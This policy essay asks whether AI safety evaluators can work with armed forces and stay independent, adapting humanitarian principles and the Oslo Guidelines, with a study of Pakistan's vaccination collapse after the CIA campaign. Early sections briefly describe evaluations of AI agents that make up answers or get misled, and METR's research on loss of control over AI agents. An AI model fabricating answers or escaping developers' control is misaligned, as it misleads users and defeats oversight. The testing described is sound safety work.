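# Can AI safety researchers work with militaries and stay independent and trusted?

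## Who is asking whom for help, and what independence means

AI safety research studies how AI systems go wrong, how people misuse them and how to prevent both. Much of the practical work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do, how it fails or whether its safeguards hold. The people who run these tests have mostly dealt with AI companies and civilian officials. Armed forces now want these testers' knowledge too, because they are buying AI systems quickly and using them in war.

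*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Britain has set aside more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030, and that American and Israeli forces use AI to identify targets in the war with Iran. It also describes an American strike on a school, allegedly based on out-of-date data. An algorithm had reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it did not catch the error.

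A researcher who can find such faults before anyone relies on the system has an obvious reason to help, but also depends on companies, colleagues abroad and a public that may believe the results partly because no army paid for them. Aid agencies have faced a similar conflict for decades. They sometimes need military aircraft to reach disaster victims, but they can lose access to people in need when a warring party thinks they belong to the other side. The rules they wrote for dealing with armed forces are a useful precedent for safety researchers.

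### The organisations on each side

A safety organisation's main work is finding, measuring or reducing the dangers of AI systems. Some are nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of the most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

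University groups do similar research, often with the nonprofits. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI companies, has co-authors from the evaluators METR and Apollo Research and from Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and MIT.

Governments have also set up civilian institutes. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

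A civilian institute can still work closely with the military. CAISI chairs a taskforce on the national security risks of AI whose first members included the Defense Department's AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce's testing covers conventional military capabilities, among other subjects.

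A safety team inside an AI company is in a different position, because its employer's main business is building and selling AI. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified use by the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) promises "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop", meaning staff with security clearances who will help improve the system over time. These researchers have an advantage over outsiders because OpenAI runs the safeguards around the model and can update them. But OpenAI also chose the customer and negotiated the terms, and a bad finding may cost it revenue. An outside organisation can decide for itself whether to work with a military, but in a company the executives decide, and a safety researcher who disagrees can object or resign.

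Whether people believe a result also depends on who did the testing. At a workshop described on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, said that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", which can bias the outcome. Brundage and colleagues make the same complaint, but they add that outside evaluators can be constrained too. A developer that gives an evaluator non-public information usually does so under a private contract, and it can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

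The other side consists of defence ministries, armed forces, military research agencies and military intelligence agencies such as the NSA. They can also provide money through a fund. Britain's National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a government venture fund for security and defence, is paying for a trial of AI agent testing by the company Conscium.

### What each side wants

Defence bodies want tests above all. The annual US defence law enacted in December 2025 orders the Defense Department to form a team to assess AI models. The team must write a department-wide framework of performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. It must also assess the department's major AI systems by 2028, according to the summary in AGORA's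 *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). That is a lot of testing to do in about two years, which gives the department a reason to look for outside help.

The Conscium trial gives an idea of what such a test involves. Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2026) describes computer-controlled characters that play the people an agent might meet at work, from a helpful colleague to someone trying to mislead it. A separate AI model scores the conversation, and human reviewers can read it to see which answer lost points. Some tests include a question that the evidence can't answer, to see whether the agent says so or makes something up. An intelligence analyst who uses an agent to prepare a briefing needs to know which it tends to do. Testers can repeat the questions after each update, because an agent that used to admit uncertainty may start guessing.

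Defence bodies also want early warning of advances in AI. The same US law creates a committee of senior defence officials to forecast how AI will develop, including systems more general than today's, and to study what adversaries are doing. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for the committee's report to Congress. Safety organisations that test unreleased models may see new abilities months before a ministry does, although their agreements with developers may forbid them from sharing what they find. A smaller request is for training. Officers who buy or operate an AI agent need to know which failures to look for, and evaluators find and record such failures as their job.

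A safety organisation's strongest motive for working with a military is the chance to stop a dangerous deployment. Cole and Wilkinson argue that without guardrails such as mandatory testing, fast investment in military AI may undermine the security it is meant to provide. Another motive is access, because an evaluator that has never seen a military system, the data it uses or the conditions it operates in can say little about how it will fail in those conditions.

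Some also hope to influence the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it helped keep the provision on model assessment in the bill through the final negotiations in Congress. If so, it gained that influence by lobbying legislators, which an organisation can do without a defence contract.

Funding can also affect independence. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, while METR relies mainly on donations and has taken no funding from AI companies. A ministry's fee can look attractive to both kinds of organisation because it does not come from the companies whose models they usually test. But the ministry uses the system being tested and may have its own reasons to want a good result.

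### Four principles from aid work

Aid agencies use four words for what they try to protect. The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) defines them in a short note, OCHA's *Humanitarian Principles* (2022):

- Humanity means addressing human suffering wherever it occurs, in order to protect life and health.
- Neutrality means taking no side in hostilities or in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies.
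- Impartiality means helping by need alone, with the most urgent cases first and no distinction by nationality, race, gender, belief, class or political opinion.
- Independence means keeping humanitarian aims separate from the political, economic, military or other aims that anyone has in the area.

Agencies hold to these principles for practical as well as moral reasons. OCHA argues that armed groups and governments will accept aid workers only if they can tell them apart from soldiers and politicians, and that aid workers cannot reach people safely without this acceptance.

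OCHA's *Guidelines On The Use of Foreign Military and Civil Defence Assets* (2007), known as the Oslo Guidelines, are the UN's rules on foreign military help after disasters. Their principles are humanity, neutrality and impartiality, but not independence. That list comes from a 1991 General Assembly resolution. The Assembly recognised independence as a further guiding principle on 17 December 2003, almost four years before the guidelines came out, in its *Strengthening of the coordination of emergency humanitarian assistance of the United Nations* (2004). The UN issued that document the following February, which probably explains why OCHA gives the year as 2004.

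*It's all relative* (Sharpe, 2023), a history of the principles, attributes the delay to how people understood independence at the time, drawing on an interview with Edward Tsui, a retired UN official who worked on the 1991 resolution. They took it to mean autonomy from states, which an organisation made up of states had no use for. The 2003 wording requires only that humanitarian *objectives* be autonomous. A civilian AI institute faces the same difficulty, since it cannot be autonomous from the government that owns it. At best it can protect its purpose and its findings from that government's other aims.

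Sharpe also shows that the principles have no single legal meaning. Their requirements depend on the text in which each organisation adopted them, and organisations have chosen different principles. Oxfam adopted impartiality and independence but not neutrality, while Médecins Sans Frontières considered dropping neutrality and kept it. A safety organisation that borrows these words therefore has to define them for its own work.

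For AI testing, independence can reasonably mean being free to choose questions, reach findings and publish them without a funder or partner deciding the result. Impartiality means applying the same standard to everyone. Neutrality keeps its meaning, but few safety organisations could claim to be fully neutral, because anyone who campaigns for or against AI regulation has entered a political controversy. In dealings with a military, the most important part of neutrality is not taking sides between states. Humanity is the reason the work exists, and for a safety organisation the nearest equivalent is protecting people from dangerous systems, whoever those people are.

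### What a safety organisation can lose

People who object to military work often say that an organisation will "lose its independence". That phrase can refer to four losses, each of which can happen without the others, as these hypothetical cases show.

| What the organisation loses | How it can lose that and keep the rest |
|---|---|
| Independence of its findings | An evaluator gives every developer the same contractual right to delete results. It treats them all alike and serves no state. Outsiders never see the contracts and go on trusting it. |
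| Impartiality between those it tests | Testers spend three weeks attacking one company's model and three days on a rival's, because they like the rival's engineers. No funder asked for this, no state gains from it and nobody outside has noticed. |
| Neutrality between states | An evaluator works only for its own government and that government's allies. It applies one method to every model, publishes whatever it finds, and researchers elsewhere rely on the numbers. |
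| The trust of others | A newspaper reports that a nonprofit held talks with a defence ministry. The nonprofit had turned the work down, but a university abroad stops sharing data with it. |

Oxfam is the clearest real example of an organization that claims independence but not neutrality among its principles. It reserves the right to take positions and insists that they be its own. An AI evaluator could likewise decide openly that it wants one group of countries to have safer military systems, and still refuse to let any ministry edit its reports.

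A testing body can also be impartial without being neutral. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to one state. It shares risk information with its Canadian counterpart and is exploring staff exchanges under the agreement in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In October 2026 it was testing the newest models after working with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). But it has also compared the hacking abilities of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of leading closed models. It found that the Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier and that the gap was narrowing. It would be unlikely to publish that if it wanted only to belittle foreign competitors. One such result does not show that the institute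 is impartial in general, but it is the kind of evidence to look for.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, calls its work "independent, rigorous measurement science". But according to the same announcement, CAISI renegotiated its agreements with developers to reflect directives from the secretary of commerce and the government's AI action plan. It also chairs a taskforce whose stated aim is to maintain American leadership in AI. CAISI may well report its measurements honestly, but it does not choose its questions freely. It would not count as independent under the UN's definition, which requires separation from political and military aims.

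Trust differs from the other three because other people decide whether to give it. An organisation can keep its methods sound and still lose its partners, as the nonprofit in the table does. It can also keep their trust for years after it stops deserving it, if nobody publishes the contract.

### An invented evaluator and its offer

The later decisions are easier to follow with an invented example, a nonprofit evaluator with 30 staff, a yearly income of $9 million and reserves of $3 million. It works with two AI companies, one civilian government institute and research partners in five countries. A defence ministry offers it $1.5 million to test an AI agent for failures for a year, in work similar to the Conscium trial.

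The contract would bring in significant money, though the invented evaluator can operate without it. It would raise the evaluator's income by a sixth, and the ministry would then provide a seventh of the total. At the present income of $300,000 per member of staff, the fee would support about five people. If the ministry then withdrew and nothing else changed, the reserves could support those five for two years. If several existing funders left in protest, the reserves would run out much faster, because they equal only four months of current income.

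The offer puts each of the four things at risk in a different way. The ministry might ask for a say over the final report, or for its agent to pass with a lower score than the evaluator requires of the two companies. Contract terms can deal with both requests. No contract can make the work neutral if the ministry's country is at war or preparing for one, because an agent that fails less often helps that country's forces. The partners in five countries will decide for themselves how they view the ministry's involvement, and some may live under governments that regard the ministry as an adversary.

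## What the Oslo Guidelines require, and how far they carry over

Governments and aid organisations began drafting the Oslo Guidelines in 1992 to settle when, and on what terms, aid agencies may use foreign soldiers after a disaster. More than 180 delegates from 45 states and 25 organisations attended the final conference in Oslo in January 1994, and the text came out that May. OCHA lists the United States, Russia, Indonesia, Kenya, NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross among the participants. Governments that lend troops therefore helped write the rules that restrict how agencies use them.

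In 2005 foreign forces joined disaster relief on an unprecedented scale, and the group that oversees the guidelines asked OCHA to update them. Norway, Switzerland and Sweden led the work, and OCHA relaunched the text in Oslo in November 2006. Another revision in November 2007 clarified the definition of "last resort" and added the word "foreign" to the title. The rules on requesting military help cover only other countries' troops, so a government remains free to use its own army for disaster relief at home.

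The UN's humanitarian agencies have agreed to the guidelines, as has the Inter-Agency Standing Committee, where those agencies coordinate with the Red Cross and large groups of charities. Many governments have endorsed the guidelines too. They do not bind those governments, but they still shape practice inside the UN. For example, UNHCR's *The Use of Military and Civil Defence Assets* (2025) tells the refugee agency's staff to consider military help only for an urgent, life-saving need that ordinary means cannot meet. AI safety organisations could likewise adopt their own code without waiting for any defence ministry to sign it.

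### What the rules require

The best-known rule is last resort. Under paragraph 5, an agency should request foreign military help only where there is no comparable civilian alternative and only military assets can meet a critical humanitarian need. The asset must be unique in both capability and availability, so a civilian helicopter that could carry the same load but is three weeks away doesn't count as an alternative for people who need food tomorrow. The guidelines are less strict about foreign civilian rescue teams, even those sent by a government.

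A later companion text, *Recommended Practices for Effective Humanitarian Civil-Military Coordination of Foreign Military Assets* (2018), sets three conditions for using foreign military assets as a last resort. Someone must have identified a specific need that available civilian assets cannot meet. The military assets must offer unique advantages in meeting that need, and they must complement what civilians are already doing. An agency must therefore name the specific gap it wants filled rather than ask for military help in general.

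The Oslo Guidelines also sort help by how close it brings soldiers to the people in need. In direct assistance, soldiers hand out goods or provide services in person. In indirect assistance, they stay at least a step away, for example by flying in supplies or aid workers. Infrastructure support means general services that disaster victims may never notice but that make relief easier, such as road repair, airspace management and power generation. OCHA prefers that soldiers not give direct assistance, because people who receive food from a soldier may stop distinguishing between soldiers and aid workers.

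Paragraph 23 bars UN agencies from using the assets of forces that "may be perceived as belligerents", or of units fighting in the affected country or region. Because the rule covers perception, it can exclude an army that has not fought, if enough people believe it has taken a side.

Paragraph 32 then sets six standards for UN agencies:

- The UN's senior humanitarian official in the country makes the request, with the consent of the affected state and on humanitarian criteria alone.
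- Agencies use military assets only as a last resort.
- The operation keeps its civilian character. A humanitarian organisation has authority over the operation as a whole, while the soldiers may stay under military command.
- Humanitarian organisations do the humanitarian work, and soldiers avoid direct assistance as far as possible.
- Military help has clear limits in time and scale from the outset, with a plan for how civilians will take over.
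- Countries that lend troops ensure that those troops respect the UN's codes of conduct and the humanitarian principles.

Under the Oslo Guidelines, an agency can run an operation without commanding the soldiers in it. The agency states clearly what it wants the unit to accomplish and leaves the commander as much latitude as possible in how to do it. The commander is responsible for the unit's safety, and lending states normally tell their commanders to decline missions that look too risky or inappropriate. Soldiers who give direct assistance should carry no weapons. Asking for help never counts as endorsing any military operation. Agencies should acknowledge the help but avoid speaking publicly for the units that give it. Lending states may not use the mission for intelligence collection, propaganda or psychological operations.

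OCHA also warns agencies against depending on military troops and aircraft, which governments mostly divert from other duties and can recall when a more important military task comes up. An agency that has planned around borrowed aircraft may lose them partway through an operation. The UN official in charge must therefore plan to release military assets as early as possible, and should regularly review the arrangements with commanders, including the criteria for ending them. Soldiers who have taken over something vital, such as an airfield or a water supply, must hand it to civilians well before they leave.

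### War, and soldiers who arrive first

The Oslo Guidelines cover natural, technological and environmental disasters in peacetime. For conflicts, agencies use the United Nations' *Guidelines On The Use of Military and Civil Defence Assets* (2003), known as the MCDA Guidelines. The UN and the European Commission launched them in Brussels in June 2003, according to UN News' *UN, European Commission launch guidelines for relief work in crises* (2003). Like the Oslo Guidelines, they do not bind states.

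The six standards in the MCDA Guidelines are almost the same as Oslo's, but they address a greater danger. Where a government cannot guarantee security, aid agencies must rely on their neutrality to stay safe. The United Nations warns that careless use of soldiers can make targets of relief workers and the people they help, and can cause agencies to lose access to people in both the current emergency and future ones. Officials therefore have to weigh the immediate need against agencies' ability to work later. The guidelines give them ten questions to consider, including whether the lending countries are parties to the conflict and how association with the military will affect the security of other organisations' staff.

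The MCDA Guidelines also note that forces handing out aid may be acting from compassion, but may also want to legitimise their mission, gather intelligence or protect themselves. Agencies should still keep some contact with armed forces, even during an offensive, because without it soldiers may hit aid workers by accident. An agency's decision to talk to a military is therefore separate from any decision to cooperate with it.

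The *Recommended Practices* set stricter rules for war than for peace. After a natural disaster in peacetime, infrastructure support is the preferred form of military help and direct assistance is the last option. Agencies should avoid both direct and indirect assistance from forces that are in combat. Safety organisations will need the wartime rules as well as the peacetime ones, since armed forces already use AI in war. A ministry that signs a contract in peacetime may also be at war before the final report is ready.

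The rule of last resort faces a different problem in Asia, where soldiers often arrive first. OCHA's *Asia-Pacific Regional Guidelines For The Use Of Foreign Military Assets*, which followed five years of regional conferences, are voluntary, and OCHA asks readers to use them together with the Oslo text. As an example of the scale of military relief in the region, Indonesia's armed forces coordinated 17 foreign military assets in a single air bridge in 2018, according to *The State of HADR in Southeast Asia 2024* (2025), a report from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies.

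Simm (2019), in *Disaster Militarism?*, compares the Oslo Guidelines with the 2014 Asia-Pacific guidelines. The Oslo Guidelines make military help a last resort, while the Asia-Pacific guidelines acknowledge that militaries are often the first to respond. Simm argues that the Oslo rule reflects European practice within Europe rather than a global standard, and that the Asia-Pacific guidelines are closer to what happens worldwide. The relevant international law is contested and not binding. In Simm's view, whether military aid complies with it depends mainly on the type of aid.

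Simm's examples come mainly from Asia, so they are better evidence that the Oslo rule does not describe Asian practice than that it describes only European practice. The two texts also conflict less than they seem to, because the last-resort rule governs requests by UN agencies, and OCHA itself notes that most foreign forces reach a disaster under agreements between governments. A government can invite a neighbour's air force on the first day without any UN agency having to show that civilian aircraft were unavailable. But the rule therefore covers only a small part of military relief, which supports Simm's main point.

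A safety organisation is in a similar position to a UN agency here. It cannot make defence bodies wait for civilian testers before they deploy AI, and a code of conduct can govern only the organisation's own part in the work. Simm's emphasis on the type of aid is also useful, because publishing a test method and tuning a targeting system could both be called "working with the military", but their risks are very different.

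### Who lends what to whom

After an earthquake, a UN official asks for help, an army lends a helicopter, and a humanitarian organisation runs the operation for the victims' benefit. When a defence ministry wants an AI agent tested, it asks civilians for their expertise and runs the operation in which the agent will work. The soldiers who rely on the agent benefit first. Civilians near the fighting may benefit too if the agent makes fewer mistakes, but a more reliable agent may also let the force attack more often.

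A reference paper that the Inter-Agency Standing Committee endorsed in 2004 prohibits humanitarian organisations from carrying out tasks on behalf of the military and from representing or implementing its policies. They must also ensure that any coordination with armed forces does not help to prolong or widen the conflict. The paper is reprinted in OCHA's *Civil-Military Guidelines & Reference for Complex Emergencies* (2008).

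Read literally, the prohibition would bar a safety organisation from testing an agent for a ministry, because that is a task on the ministry's behalf. But an aid agency gives up little of its purpose by refusing such tasks, because it can feed people without working for an army. A safety organisation exists to find failures in dangerous AI systems, and armed forces own some of those systems. If it refuses all military work, it leaves them to other testers or to none. The reasons behind the prohibition still apply to a safety organisation, since it also depends on the trust of people abroad. It therefore makes sense for it to start from the prohibition and depart from it only for a specific reason that it can state in public.

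The 2004 paper lets agencies give armed forces one kind of help, information that protects people. Agencies may tell a force where their staff and buildings are, when a convoy will travel and where large numbers of civilians are moving. They must not share anything that could endanger lives or compromise their neutrality and impartiality. OCHA's booklet leaves some hard questions open, including how to stop a force from misusing information about civilians and whether an agency that informs one side must inform the others.

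How the coordinates reach the military also matters. In Yemen, according to the *Recommended Practices*, OCHA collected them from aid organisations and made them anonymous before passing them to the military forces concerned. Other systems run through a foreign ministry or directly through the armed forces, which may lead outsiders to conclude that the aid organisations support the military operation.

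A warning that an AI agent makes up answers is similar to a hospital's coordinates, since both can prevent a deadly mistake. The coordinates help an army do little besides avoid hitting the hospital, but a full list of an agent's failures can also help it build a better agent, which it can use for whatever it likes.

An evaluator gives a ministry expertise and receives money in return. The money moves from the military to civilians, as assets do under the Oslo Guidelines. The *Recommended Practices* count funding and commercial contracting among "foreign military assets", alongside aircraft and engineers. By that definition, a foreign defence ministry that pays an evaluator is supplying a military asset, much as an air force does when it lends civilians a helicopter. A fee from the evaluator's own government falls outside the definition but creates the same risk of dependence. The rules on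 borrowed assets can therefore apply to the money unchanged, but several must be reversed to fit the expertise.

### Rules that carry over unchanged

The warning against dependence applies almost word for word to a safety organisation. A ministry can withdraw money, computing power, data or security clearances when its priorities change, just as an air force can recall its helicopters. Before signing, the hypothetical evaluator would need to know how it could manage without the ministry's fee. The last-resort principle also applies to funding, so the evaluator should ask whether a civilian funder would pay for the same work.

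The guidelines' limits on time and scale also carry over unchanged. A testing contract can meet them by covering "one agent, for one year" rather than "support for the ministry's AI programme", which sets no end date or scale. The exit plan for a relief operation explains how civilians will take over from soldiers, and a testing contract needs a similar plan for the ministry's own staff, or another tester, to take over from the evaluator. Regular reviews are worth copying too, because a ministry's needs can change a great deal in a year.

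Under principles the Inter-Agency Standing Committee agreed in 1995, humanitarian organisations, not political authorities, decide whether to accept military assets, and they use only humanitarian criteria. An AI safety nonprofit can follow the same rule by having its own leadership decide whether to work with a military, on safety grounds. A civilian government institute can't choose its research questions freely, but it can at least record whether it chose a project or was instructed to do it.

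The ban on exploiting relief missions for intelligence is relevant to AI testing because evaluators often know things about companies' unreleased models that those companies have told nobody else, and they may hold data from foreign universities. A ministry could learn some of this through casual conversation with a tester. A contract should rule that out. It should also stop the ministry from using the evaluator's name to promote a system, which would be the equivalent of propaganda.

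The no-endorsement rule carries over, but it is weaker than it sounds. OCHA can declare that a request for helicopters is not an endorsement, but an armed group may still see it as one. An evaluator that publishes the same disclaimer can face the same problem.

Openness is difficult for a similar reason. Under the Oslo rule, an agency acknowledges military help without speaking for the military, and an evaluator can do the same. The 2004 paper adds that both disclosing and concealing contact with armed forces can arouse suspicion, and that not publicising the contact is sometimes reasonable. Aid workers may have to keep it quiet to stay alive. Few evaluators face that danger, and their results are more useful when outsiders know who paid for them, so they should disclose more than an aid agency would.

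One agency's choice can also harm others. In OCHA's example, an organisation travels with an armed escort, and local people may then doubt the neutrality of every other aid organisation in the area. Aid agencies therefore try to agree on a common approach. Similarly, if one well-known evaluator takes a defence contract, officials abroad may begin to doubt the independence of other evaluators. An evaluator can at least warn its peers before it signs such a contract.

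### Rules that must change direction

The last-resort test has to be reversed when a safety organisation lends expertise to a military. An aid agency must show that no civilian could do the soldiers' job, so a safety organisation should have to show that nobody with less independence to lose could do the testing. The ministry's own staff, a contractor or a civilian government institute might be able to do it, but the alternative must be comparable. An office that reports to the general who bought the system may have the skill to test it but be unable to give it a failing result. The need must also be critical, which for a safety organisation means that a failure could seriously hurt people. The invented evaluator would have to compare itself with companies such as Conscium, which already does similar work.

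If a safety organisation applies this rule too strictly, it may arrive after the ministry has deployed the system and people have begun to rely on it. Asian governments that send for military aircraft on the first day of a disaster are avoiding a similar delay. The Oslo standard already allows for this, since a civilian alternative counts only if it is available in time. A testing office that will be ready in two years would therefore not count as an alternative for a system that goes into service next month.

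In disaster relief, the degrees of contact measure how close soldiers get to people in need, so for AI testing they have to be redefined by how close the researcher's work is to the use of force. Publishing a test method that anyone can use is the equivalent of infrastructure support. Training officers to recognise common failures, or testing an agent that summarises documents, is closer to indirect assistance. Testing a system that recommends targets, with the military's own data, is direct assistance. The order of preference and the wartime rule stay the same, so an organisation that follows the aid agencies' example would stop at published methods when a force is in combat. The drawback is that testers cannot find the faults in a targeting system they never see.

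The rule on civilian control changes most. No ministry will give a nonprofit authority over a military operation, so a safety organisation can model its role on the army's under the Oslo Guidelines, rather than the aid agency's. An army that lends its people keeps command of them, chooses how to carry out the task and may decline a mission that looks inappropriate. A safety organisation that lends its testers should insist on the same terms. The ministry may say what it wants to know about the agent, but the safety organisation designs the tests, supervises its own staff and can refuse a test it considers wrong.

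Not every rule should be reversed mechanically. Under the sixth Oslo standard, the lender respects the borrower's principles, so an exact reversal would have researchers adopt the military's code. The standard is meant to protect the civilian character of the work, which requires the civilian side's principles to prevail whichever side is lending. In a testing contract, the ministry should therefore accept the evaluator's standards of evidence.

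### Rules that fail

The bar on belligerents does not carry over as an automatic rule for every safety organisation. An aid agency that may not use one army's helicopters can look for another's and still deliver food. AI testers have no such substitute, because the military that owns the faulty system is the one that needs the test. A strict bar would keep outside testers away from forces at war, whose errors can do the most harm.

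There is still a good argument for keeping the bar on cooperating with belligerents. An evaluator that improves a belligerent's systems has helped one side fight, whatever its motives, and may have helped prolong the war. The 2004 paper allows an agency to cooperate with belligerents only in extreme and exceptional circumstances and as a last resort. A safety organisation that claims to be neutral between states should keep both the bar and that exception. One that openly supports a particular group of countries has already given up the neutrality that the bar protects, but it should still decide before signing an agreement what it will do if its partner goes to war.

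The rule on consent carries over even less well. A state struck by a disaster can refuse foreign soldiers, even when it has asked the UN for other help. The people most exposed to a military AI system's errors may live in an enemy's territory, and nobody will ask them whether they want it tested or used. The 2004 paper suggests that agencies seek advance acceptance of their military contacts from all parties to a conflict, but a government seems very unlikely to accept work that improves its opponent's targeting software.

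The Oslo rules on cost offer little help with fees. Foreign military assistance is normally free to the affected state, so no one earns anything from it. Under a testing contract, the military pays the evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to please it. Working for free would remove that reason, but the evaluator's donors would then be subsidising a defence budget. OCHA raises a similar objection when it asks states that lend military assets for relief not to cover the cost from development funds.

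An organisation can turn the rules that carry over, including the weaker form of the bar on belligerents, into questions and answer them in writing before it replies to a ministry.

| Rule in aid work | How it carries over | Question for a safety organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Last resort, for money | Unchanged | Would a civilian funder pay for the same work? |
| Last resort, for expertise | Reversed | Could anyone with less independence to lose do this work well enough and in time, and could people get hurt if nobody does it? |
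| Degrees of contact | Reversed | How many steps lie between the work and a decision to use force? |
| No belligerent forces | Automatic only for organisations that claim neutrality | Is this force at war, could others see it as a party to one, and what happens to the contract if a war begins? |
| Decision on humanitarian criteria | Unchanged for nonprofits, limited for government institutes | Who decides, and do the reasons concern safety alone? |
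| Civilian control | Reversed: the lender's rights matter | Does the organisation design the tests, supervise its own staff and keep the right to refuse a test? |
| Limits and exit | Unchanged | On what date does the work end, and who does the testing afterwards? |
| Respect for humanitarian principles | Stays with the civilian side | Will the ministry accept the organisation's standards of evidence? |
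| No dependence | Unchanged | Could the organisation lose the money, data and computing power next month and carry on? |
| No endorsement, and public acknowledgement | Unchanged, but outsiders may not believe the disclaimer | Can the organisation disclose the work without speaking for the ministry? |
| No intelligence collection or propaganda | Unchanged | What could the ministry learn about other developers or partners, and may it use the organisation's name? |
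| Care for other agencies | Unchanged | Which other evaluators could lose trust because of this contract, and do they know about it? |

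## What lost neutrality has cost aid organisations

Aid agencies keep their distance from armed forces because they expect people who distrust aid agencies to refuse their help, or even to attack their staff. Economists have measured refusal unusually well in Pakistan, where an intelligence agency used a vaccination campaign as cover. There is less evidence on attacks, and several studies have found little or no link between military involvement and violence against aid workers.

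### Pakistan after the CIA's vaccination campaign

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann's *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022) estimated how far vaccination fell after Pakistanis learned what the CIA had done. According to their 2021 working paper of the same title, the CIA received information in the summer of 2010 that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad. It wanted proof before American forces entered Pakistan, so it tried to get DNA from the children in the compound to compare with that of bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston.

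The CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a vaccination campaign in Abbottabad as cover for collecting DNA from Osama bin Laden's family. Afridi hired health workers without telling them the real purpose. In March 2011 they began vaccinating children against hepatitis B in a poor part of the city, and a few weeks later they moved to the rich suburb where bin Laden's compound stood. It is still unclear whether they got the DNA. American special forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the scheme on 11 July. The Oslo Guidelines forbid states that lend troops for relief from using the mission to gather intelligence, but they did not cover this campaign. The CIA had set it up without the knowledge of Pakistan's health authorities, and no aid agency had a chance to object.

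As far as the two economists know, the vaccine itself was safe. But the Pakistani Taliban had long told parents that vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims, and now they could point to vaccinators who really had worked for the CIA. They stepped up their campaign and issued religious edicts, including one in June 2012 that cited Afridi as proof that polio workers could be spies.

A simple comparison of vaccination rates before and after July 2011 would not isolate the effect of these events, because rates also change with the economy and with health spending. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann therefore used a method called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in places where an event should have had a strong effect and subtracts the change in places where it should have had a weak one:

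effect = (rate after − rate before, strongly affected places) − (rate after − rate before, weakly affected places)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that vaccination fell from 50% to 40% in the strongly affected places and from 50% to 48% in the others. The estimated effect would be a fall of 8 percentage points, because the strongly affected places would probably have lost the other 2 points anyway.

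The economists expected the events to have had the most effect in districts where a coalition of Islamist parties with close ties to the Pakistani Taliban had won the largest share of the vote in the 2008 election. The coalition won only 3% of the vote nationally, but more than 20% in some districts. Parents in those districts were more likely to hear the Taliban's claims and to believe them.

The economists used children's dates of birth to separate parents who decided before the news came out from those who decided after. Most Pakistani children who get a first polio dose get it in their first three months, so the parents of a child born well before July 2011 had usually decided before the news came out, while the parents of a child born afterwards could already know about it when they decided. The economists left children born in between out of the main comparison. For polio, these were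 the children born from March to June 2011.

The data came from a household survey of 18,795 children under two in 115 districts, which hold 97% of Pakistan's population. A child counted as vaccinated only if the interviewer had seen the vaccination card, since parents' memories are unreliable. The full calculation uses each district's exact vote share instead of sorting districts into two groups. It also allows each district, month of birth and age at interview to have its own normal vaccination rate.

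The method works only if, without the scandal, vaccination would have followed the same trend in both kinds of district. The economists couldn't observe that directly, so they checked children born earlier. Among them, the gap between districts with high and low Islamist support fluctuated around zero with no trend, which makes the assumption plausible.

### What the 23% to 39% figure means

In the published result, vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to districts at the 10th percentile. A district at the 90th percentile had a higher Islamist vote share than nine-tenths of districts, while one at the 10th percentile had a higher share than only one-tenth. The lower figure is for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, and the higher figure is for the measles vaccine.

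The subtraction removes any loss of trust that was the same in every district, so the estimate may miss part of the damage across Pakistan as a whole. The figures are also percentages of an already low rate, since only 42% of the children in the polio comparison had a first dose that an interviewer could confirm.

Working-paper versions give smaller numbers, mainly because they use a different unit. The 2021 paper reports a fall of 12% to 20% for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely the districts' vote shares are spread) of Islamist support. It also gives the 23% to 39% range, which compares districts at the 90th and 10th percentiles. The two results agree if those districts are about two standard deviations apart.

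An earlier version, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2017), estimated the fall at 9% to 13% per standard deviation. It left out the capital, Islamabad, which the later version includes, but adding one district seems unlikely to explain the whole change. The older figure still circulates in a research brief that the economists wrote for the Cato Institute, an American think tank.

Vaccination rates fell more among girls than boys. For each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, the share of boys with a first polio dose fell by 4.5 percentage points and the share of girls by about 7.3. This fits the sterilisation rumour, which was mostly about girls. For measles, the extra fall among girls was small enough that it could be due to chance.

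Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also found that vaccination rates fell most where people got their news from religious leaders, relatives and local gatherings. The fall was larger where more of the people who relied on religious leaders also supported the Taliban. If news of the scandal alone had put parents off, rates should have fallen most where people followed Pakistan's main newspapers and television channels, which covered the scandal well and generally supported vaccination. The findings suggest that the CIA did much of its harm by making an existing propaganda campaign believable. The economists call the evidence suggestive, and the survey they used dates from 2013, so the scandal may have influenced the answers.

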